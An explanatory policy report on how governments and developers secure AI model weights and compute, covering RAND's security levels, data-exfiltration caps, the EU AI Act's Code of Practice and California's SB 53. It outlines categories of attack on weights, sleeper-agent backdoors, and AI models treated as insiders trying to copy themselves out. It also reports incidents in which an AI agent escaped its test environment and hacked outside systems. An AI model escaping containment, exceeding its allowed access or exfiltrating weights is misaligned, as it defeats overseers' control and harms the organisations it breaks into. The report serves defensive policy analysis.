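# How the UK, the US, the EU and other governments secure AI model weights and computing power

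## Model weights, computing power and who might steal them

Model weights are the trained numbers that encode what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Compute means the chips, servers, networks and data centres used to train and run AI models. Private companies own most of both. Governments now care how well those companies guard them, because a hostile state or criminal group that obtained a copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day) could use it. The United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea have all acted on this, but their measures differ in form and in how far they are compulsory.

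### What a stolen copy is worth

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer ends up with a set of files containing the final weights, which hold nearly everything the training achieved. The software that runs the model is small by comparison, and much of it is public.

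Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights does not have to collect data, do the research or pay for training, and pays only to run the model. The developer also has no way to block the thief's dangerous requests or cut off access.

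Someone who steals a model's weights still needs enough chips to run it. They also need to know its architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, although RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights themselves. The weights also don't teach the thief how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights, which give a capability that works at once, with stolen know-how about training, which can be useful over several generations of models, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. Know-how is also much harder to protect, since an engineer can pass it on in conversation. A terabyte of weights can't be passed on that way, which is one reason RAND chose weights as the thing to guard.

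A developer rarely has just one copy of the weights. During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the system regularly saves a full copy so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, the public service customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Researchers may also make copies for experiments, which a company can lose track of.

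Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but they are vulnerable during use because chips need them in readable form for calculations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in a paper on confidential inference that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for AI at scale. The paper also treats the owner of a model and the company that hosts it as separate parties, each with its own secrets to keep. A partial remedy is confidential computing, which uses hardware that decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the machine, where even the machine's operator should not be able to read them. It normally comes with attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that the machine is using exactly the approved hardware, software and weights. The commercial versions have gaps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard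 for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force, point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

### Five different events

Theft of model weights is a loss of secrecy, one of several problems that policy documents often treat as a single problem called "securing AI". The attacker copies the file, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Once the weights have been copied, the owner cannot reverse the loss.

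Tampering changes what a model does without stealing it. An attacker might edit the weights directly, or slip poisoned examples into the training data so that the model behaves well until some trigger appears. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites researchers who built "sleeper agent" models that passed their evaluations and misbehaved later. Tampering could be worse than theft for a government that runs its own services on a model.

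Sabotage can disable a data centre's machines without any hacking. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East in March 2026. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attempt to sabotage a single unnamed component, which would have shut a site for months.

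People who use compute without authorisation want the machines' processing power rather than the models or data stored on them. A hacker may run jobs through a hijacked cloud account. A customer barred by export rules from buying advanced chips may rent them through a front company, in which case the data centre's owner is paid and no model is stolen.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers openly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. It becomes a security problem when an outsider sends a rival's model large numbers of questions through ordinary accounts and trains a competing model on the answers. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that DeepSeek used ChatGPT's outputs in this way. Because the outsider imitates the model without taking its weights, a law against stealing files may not apply.

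Published lists of threats categorise them differently. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information, lists theft of models, compromise of the data they process, attempts to modify or disrupt them, and breaches caused by autonomous AI agents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage. The categories matter because a measure against one threat can be useless against another. For example, a cap on the data leaving a data centre slows theft but does not stop poisoned data from coming in, and encrypting the weights does not prevent distillation.

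### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up a list of 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing genuine credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going round that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- attacks peculiar to AI, distillation among them
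- eavesdropping and other indirect access to data or networks
- physical entry
- compromise of a supplier
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a device. Spending heavily on defences against one category does not make up for neglecting another, since each can be a separate route to the same file. The experts largely agreed on the importance of insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or alters a model. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider.

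RAND then sorted attacks into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The sizes below come from the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to the weights |
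| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Interfaces that make copying hard even for authorised staff; two-person approval of sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
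| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the measures of those below it, and the cost rises steeply. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good corporate practice. SL3 starts to change how researchers work. At that level, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through a restricted channel, at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. It also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

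RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attacker its level is meant to stop, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. RAND intends the levels for calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

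In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable, and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Part of the reason is that a company can interview an applicant's referees but cannot legally run a government security clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Companies also cannot get some of the technology. IFP says that the US government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper techniques, and the government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chips is open to private firms only when they work on government contracts. IFP also wants the intelligence agencies to mount realistic attacks on AI systems, using methods that commercial testers cannot replicate.

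Cost is another reason for government involvement. IFP estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and a company that paid for such security alone would lose ground to rivals that did not. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that firms do not bear all the harm that a breach does to national security or to their competitors, so they will probably spend too little on security. That argument also supports government involvement at security levels well below SL5.

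The 2024 judgement is partly out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is enough to build SL5 sites today, provided the sites only run finished models and their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such a site might suit a defence ministry or an emergency service. Training at SL5 looks harder. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029, but concedes that its isolation rules may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

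### How long a theft takes

Defenders can exploit the large size of model weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the system the Beijing company released in July 2026. RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief will keep only four bits (half a byte) of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. The file would then be 2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes, compared with 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A line that carries 10 gigabits per second moves 1.25 gigabytes per second, so copying the smaller file would take 1,400 ÷ 1.25 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

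For SL3, RAND suggests limiting the output of systems on which researchers run their own code to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At SL4, hardware would limit all data leaving the protected site to about 5% a year, a looser limit because it covers all connections together. RAND also warns that even part of a model may be dangerous, and recommends planning as if the useful portion were a tenth of the file or less.

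| Transfer rate | Whole file (1,400 GB) | A tenth of it (140 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, no cap | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5% of the file per year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the file per year | 100 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 400 years | 40 years |

As the right-hand column shows, the discount matters because an operator who calculates a 5% cap from the size of the full file may gain only two years of protection.

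A cap on the data leaving a data centre does not depend on detecting the attacker. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. But the cap also limits the responses sent to legitimate users. An annual cap of 5 per cent of 1,400 gigabytes allows 70 gigabytes a year. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 550 tokens a second for the entire site, which might be enough for a research group but is far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about caps, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

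Compression may narrow the gap, because text compresses far more easily than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sketches a design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker one, and the weaker one writes the full reply. A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out by hand, and a pocket-sized disk can hold 1,400 gigabytes, so RAND's higher levels include searches and device bans.

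### Models that anyone can download

None of this protects Kimi K3, because Moonshot AI published its weights. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that users can download, modify and run Kimi K3 themselves. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* placed it just behind two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on many benchmarks.

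RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A rule against theft can therefore protect, at most, the lead that closed models hold over the best open ones. A government could instead try to restrict open release. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reviewed options including bans on wide distribution, export controls and staged release. It also said that if other countries with capable developers do not restrict release, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

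I would not, on this evidence, be right to call theft rules pointless, and few people in the debate do.

New and dangerous abilities first appear in the most advanced models, and The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased internal models are the most worth stealing. Anyone who relies on an open model still needs to know that nobody has tampered with it. Anyone who downloads 1,400 gigabytes of weights also needs chips with enough memory to hold them, so controls on compute still have some effect when the weights are freely available and can no longer be controlled.

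### The tools and their reach

Governments use eight main kinds of tool against these events:

- legal duties on developers to secure their models
- duties to disclose security measures
- export controls on weights and on access to models
- controls on AI chips and on their remote use
- security rules for data centres
- terms in government purchasing, and arrangements for early access to models
- voluntary guidance, technical standards and publicly funded research
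- criminal and trade secret law after a theft

Each government's reach depends a good deal on geography. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the United States, which also has the most AI data centre capacity. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are based in China. The UK is home to Google DeepMind's head office but, like the EU, depends largely on models owned by companies elsewhere.

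## Legal duties to secure a model in the EU, South Korea and China

The AI Act, the European Union's (EU's) general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most capable AI models to secure them. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2026. South Korea and China have laws that partly overlap with this duty but don't mention model weights. The United Kingdom has no such law.

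### Which models the EU duty covers

The security duty applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

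Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception.

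The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

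The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a Californian developer that sells access in Europe has to protect weights it keeps in Texas. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025.

### Article 55 and recital 115

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires the developer to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate" or mention weights.

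Recital 115 mentions weights. Recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. This one says the protection should take into account accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, ways round the safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as operational security, cybersecurity policies, and controls on digital and physical access. A break-in that alters the weights would count as unauthorised access. It is harder to say whether distillation is covered, and neither text mentions it.

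Many developers rent their data centres but are still responsible for protecting the physical infrastructure, so they have to get adequate protection from their landlords by contract. The EU's data centre laws bind the landlords directly.

### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories may rely on it until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. A developer that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its opening objectives (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*).

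Commitment 6 of the Code covers security. A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers that its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The goal must also reflect what the company's models can do now and are likely to do later. Foreign intelligence services are covered only as "other expected threat actors", so a company could in theory leave them out by claiming not to expect them, although a frontier developer would find that hard to defend.

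An appendix, also in the Future of Life Institute edition, lists the measures that should meet the goal. It begins with ordinary office security, such as strong passwords, email filters and prompt software updates, and then turns to the weights:

- **Storage.** The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds the weights, and gets an alert if anyone copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
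- **Encryption.** The company encrypts stored and travelling weights to at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. It decrypts them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents. It uses confidential computing "as appropriate".
- **Access.** Only the people and software that need the weights get access to them, and the company rechecks the list at least every six months. Its security team reviews any software that can reach the weights. The interfaces make copying difficult, for instance by limiting how much data they put out, and few people can work outside them.
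- **Insiders.** The company runs background checks on anyone who might be able to read or change the weights, trains staff to report suspicious behaviour, and tests the integrity of its personnel from time to time. AI models count as possible insiders too, so the company runs them in isolated environments and checks training data for tampering.
- **Testing.** Hired attackers probe the defences, and members of the public can earn rewards for finding flaws. Independent reviewers examine the company's security if its own expertise is inadequate.

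The condition on outside reviews is a weak point because it lets a company that trusts its own security team largely assess itself. A team that has missed a flaw is poorly placed to know that its expertise is inadequate.

A signatory may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. It must then justify the change in its Model Report, which it submits to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report also sets out the Security Goal and explains how the signatory's measures meet it, but the public sees at most a summary.

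### How long protection lasts, and the exemption

Signatories must protect a model until they securely delete its weights or the weights are available for anyone to download. This duty continues after a signatory withdraws the model from sale, since a thief could still run an old copy.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with downloadable weights, because nobody needs to steal a model if a better one is free. The exemption therefore covers more models whenever somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, for example, every weaker closed model became exempt.

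The rule is harder to apply in practice, because models seldom rank in the same order on every test. A closed model might be worse than Kimi K3 at programming but better at biology, and the exemption does not specify how to decide which is inferior.

The exemption also makes more sense for theft than for tampering. A hospital or bank that relies on a modest closed model needs it to be unaltered, however good the free alternatives are. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the law still requires developers to provide an adequate level of protection for any model with systemic risk. Developers of exempt models can't use Commitment 6 to determine what counts as adequate.

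### From SL3 to a goal the developer sets

The Code's third draft, from March 2025, was stricter about which attackers signatories had to stop. It would have required them to reach at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, which means withstanding well-resourced criminal groups and insiders. It also raised the prospect of SL4 and SL5 for more dangerous models. The final text sets no minimum level. It cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance, and the Model Report must describe how far the company's measures align with such standards or guidance.

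Many of the measures that RAND associates with SL3 and even SL4 are still in the appendix, but without RAND's figures.

| Subject | Final Code | RAND's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Multi-factor authentication | The same, from SL1 |
| Outside testing | Reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate; red-teaming "as appropriate" | Penetration tests by outsiders, from SL2 |
| Staff with access | Limit the number who can work outside hardened interfaces | SL3: at most 50 with direct access, at most 20 able to copy |
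| Outgoing data | Hardened interfaces, with output limits as an example | SL3: under 1% of the file per year from systems where researchers run their own code |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Confidential computing, from SL4 |

A signatory could therefore adopt every measure in the appendix and still fall short of SL3 if it let 500 people copy the weights or set a high limit on outgoing data. Another could use the same list to go well beyond SL3. The drafters' statement on the final version mentions only difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and does not explain this specific change.

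The difference matters most when a company wants to spend less on security. The AI Office could have asked under the third draft whether the company's defences would stop a ten-person criminal operation with a million dollars. The final text lets the company choose which attacker to defend against, so the AI Office first has to argue about whether that choice was right.

### Models still in the laboratory

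The duty may not cover a model that the developer has not released, as the lawyer Zhang Ying explains in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market. Article 55 might therefore not apply to a model that a company tests but never means to sell.

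Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that developers' duties begin before a model's release. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for testing before a model's first release, and recital 115 calls for protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* instructs companies to notify the Commission once they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. Signatories to the Code also accept that their security measures cover a model's whole life, including development before release.

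The stronger reading is probably that the duty covers a model on its way to market but may not cover one meant to stay inside the company. That gap would matter because unreleased models are worth so much to a thief. It may be narrower in practice, since developers tend to keep released and unreleased models on the same clusters, behind the same logins, and defences built for one will usually protect the other.

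### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains Commitment 6, so xAI made the same commitment to protect weights as the full signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

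According to the European Commission, most of the relevant companies had signed the Code and were implementing it by the summer of 2026. Article 55 still binds Meta and the Chinese developers for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU. They have no agreed list of measures to follow, so they have to make their own case that their security is adequate.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

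For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still prefers these dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

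The AI Office soon used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. The first formal requests came on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator. Mätzler had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, which contains the security duty. By Huxiu's count, more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

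The Commission took a harder tone in September, after reports that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October it emerged that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two of these incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the Office made the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as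 saying they dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

These cases involve models that escaped rather than theft by outsiders. They still bear on the protection of weights, because the isolated environments meant to contain a model are also among the Code's defences against a model copying itself elsewhere. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and the AI Office has acted as though it does.

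The only formal steps made public so far are requests for information. No authority has announced a fine, order or recall over the security of model weights.

Later changes to the AI Act have not affected the security duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

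### Can the EU enforce "adequate"?

Critics of the EU approach object that nobody can enforce a word like "adequate", and the Code's wording partly supports their objection. Each signatory sets its own Security Goal, and the appendix on security measures uses the phrase "as appropriate" five times, including in the items on confidential computing and red-teaming. A company accused of weak security could reply that it had met its own goal and had judged that the measures it left out were not appropriate.

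The usual argument against writing a fixed list of security measures into law is that it would soon be out of date. The AI Act's exact threshold of 10^25 covered a handful of models when the law passed, but the law's drafting experts soon expected it to cover hundreds. Security advice ages too, as RAND's revised view of SL5 shows. A law that listed the best measures of 2024 would now require too little in some areas.

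Each side has a point about a different part of the duty. The Code is more specific about security measures than its critics allow. A signatory that has no register of where its weights are, and no equivalent measure, has clearly not done what it promised. The AI Office can find this out from the Model Report or by asking the company. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, so it can specify what "adequate" means for individual companies without waiting for a general definition.

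The weak part of the final Code is that it sets no minimum attacker that companies must be able to stop. The worry that rules will become outdated is a poor reason for leaving this out. The third draft specified the attacker and let companies choose and update their tools. A requirement to stop a criminal syndicate does not become outdated the way a list of software does, although the same budget will buy a stronger attack as hacking tools get cheaper. The final Code does nearly the opposite, specifying details as fine as the type of network login (a standard called 802.1x) but not the attacker.

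A European technical standard could still supply one. Article 55 provides for such standards, and a company that followed one would be presumed to comply.

Enforcement also depends on having people who can tell good security from bad. The drafting experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as an example of how to recruit them. In a later study cited by Lawfare, the organisation Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

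### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by government decree that is ten times the EU's. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The article does not mention weights, theft or the cybersecurity of the model. A regulator might argue that theft is one of the risks a company should reduce, but the company would have much less guidance than under recital 115. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

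China's Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who operates a computer network to guard it against unauthorised access and prevent the data on it from being leaked, stolen or altered, with stricter requirements for more important systems. This duty seems to cover model weights, since weights on a company's servers are data on a network. It is broader than the EU's duty in that it has no compute threshold. But it protects weights like any other file, and the requirements depend on the importance of the system rather than on what a stolen model could do.

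The amendments to that law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to improving the monitoring of risks, but gives developers no specific duty to secure their models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly cover other matters, such as the content that public services produce, the data used to develop them, and security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. They do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China. Neither South Korea nor China has an equivalent of Article 55(1)(d), although China has a general duty that incidentally covers weights.

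### The UK position

The UK has no equivalent either. It regulates AI through existing laws on matters such as data protection, competition, product safety and online safety, none of which deals with the theft of a model as such. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that the country had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It also stressed that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of powers to examine models, require incident reports and halt a release. The theft of weights is not among them, and the closest gap is the lack of controls on how companies train, contain and use models before release.

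The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, but it has no law to enforce, while the EU's AI Office does but is short of specialists. One result is that the most specific legal duty on London-based Google DeepMind to secure its models comes from the EU. Google offers its models there and has signed the Code, so its commitments cover those models' weights wherever it keeps them, including in Britain.

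In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which set out the new government's programme, but the government has not introduced a bill. In September 2026 it seemed to leave room for one, when a spokesperson told Business Quarter (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026) that nobody should assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient". A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about new work on cyber defence and incident response but did not announce a frontier AI bill.

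Narayan did raise the possibility of strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and is meant to protect essential services such as energy, health and water. The government tabled a new clause soon afterwards. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article opposing the clause, that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model, and that ministers could then inspect the developer and require tests. If Smith is right, the UK would gain a power over foreign companies that it now lacks. However, the purpose would still be to protect the British service that relies on the model, and a power to inspect developers is not the same as a standing duty on them to keep weights safe.

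Smith's main objection is that regulation delays access to new models, on which British companies depend. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The gap is fairly small, and the UK had no frontier AI law, so the figures do not show that a security duty in particular would lead developers to delay or withhold models.

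The latest ministerial comments suggest that the UK is unlikely to introduce a bill. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, believed domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI. This argument has some force because few frontier developers are based in the UK, but the EU is in much the same position and made security a condition of selling to its market.

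## Duties to disclose security measures in the United States

A disclosure duty lets a developer choose how to protect its model weights, but requires it to tell the government or the public what it has chosen. American lawmakers have so far preferred this approach to a direct security duty like the EU's. A presidential order of October 2023 provided for reports to the federal government, but it was in force only until January 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a description of their security measures. Similar duties begin in New York in 2027 and in Illinois in 2028.

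### Executive Order 14110 (revoked)

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Commerce Secretary to require regular reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were general-purpose models powerful enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Each company had to report:

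- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated threats
- who owned and who possessed the weights, and the physical and cyber security measures that protected them
- how the model performed in red-teaming (tests in which experts try to make it do harm), and what the company had done to make it safer

The first item dealt with tampering during training, and the second mainly with theft. Asking about possession as well as ownership made sense because a developer's weights often sit in a data centre that another company runs. The duty applied to both released and unreleased models. It also applied to companies that only intended to build a model, so officials could have learned of weak security before the weights existed.

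The order left the thresholds to the Commerce Department. Until the department set them, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would not have had to be reported and could still have trained a covered model in about four months, although the developer would then have had to report the model.

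A president needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. This avoided a vote in Congress, but it also let the next president end the duty without one. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

The order set no minimum security standard, but it would have let officials see how each company guarded its weights. No federal rule has replaced it. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, developers give the government access to certain advanced models only if they choose to, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

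### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025) and is the only one of the three state laws already in force.

The duty to disclose how weights are secured applies to "large frontier developers". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Compute used for later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 total. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the compute threshold matches the one in Biden's order and is higher than the EU's 10^25.

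Because of the revenue test, a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but few customers does not have to describe how it secures its weights, even though they might be worth as much to a thief as a larger company's. It only has to publish a basic report on each model it deploys, with details such as the release date and intended uses.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, the seventh of which is its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders. This covers theft, tampering and insider threat, but does not seem to cover distillation or the sabotage and misuse of computing power.

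The law does not define "unreleased". The word might cover only the weights of models that the company has not yet launched, or it might cover any weights that the company has not published, including those of a closed-weight model already on sale. The second reading is probably better. "Model weight" is a defined term in the law, so "unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, and the law uses a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. The first reading would also oddly let a company stop describing how it protects a model once the model launches, even though the weights are as secret as before.

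On either reading, California's duty covers models that the developer uses only internally. The Californian law is clearer on this point than the EU's security duty, which may not cover a model that the developer never intends to sell.

### A description that becomes binding

SB 53 does not require any particular security measure. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company with weak security could apparently comply by describing it accurately.

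The description has legal force once the company publishes it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

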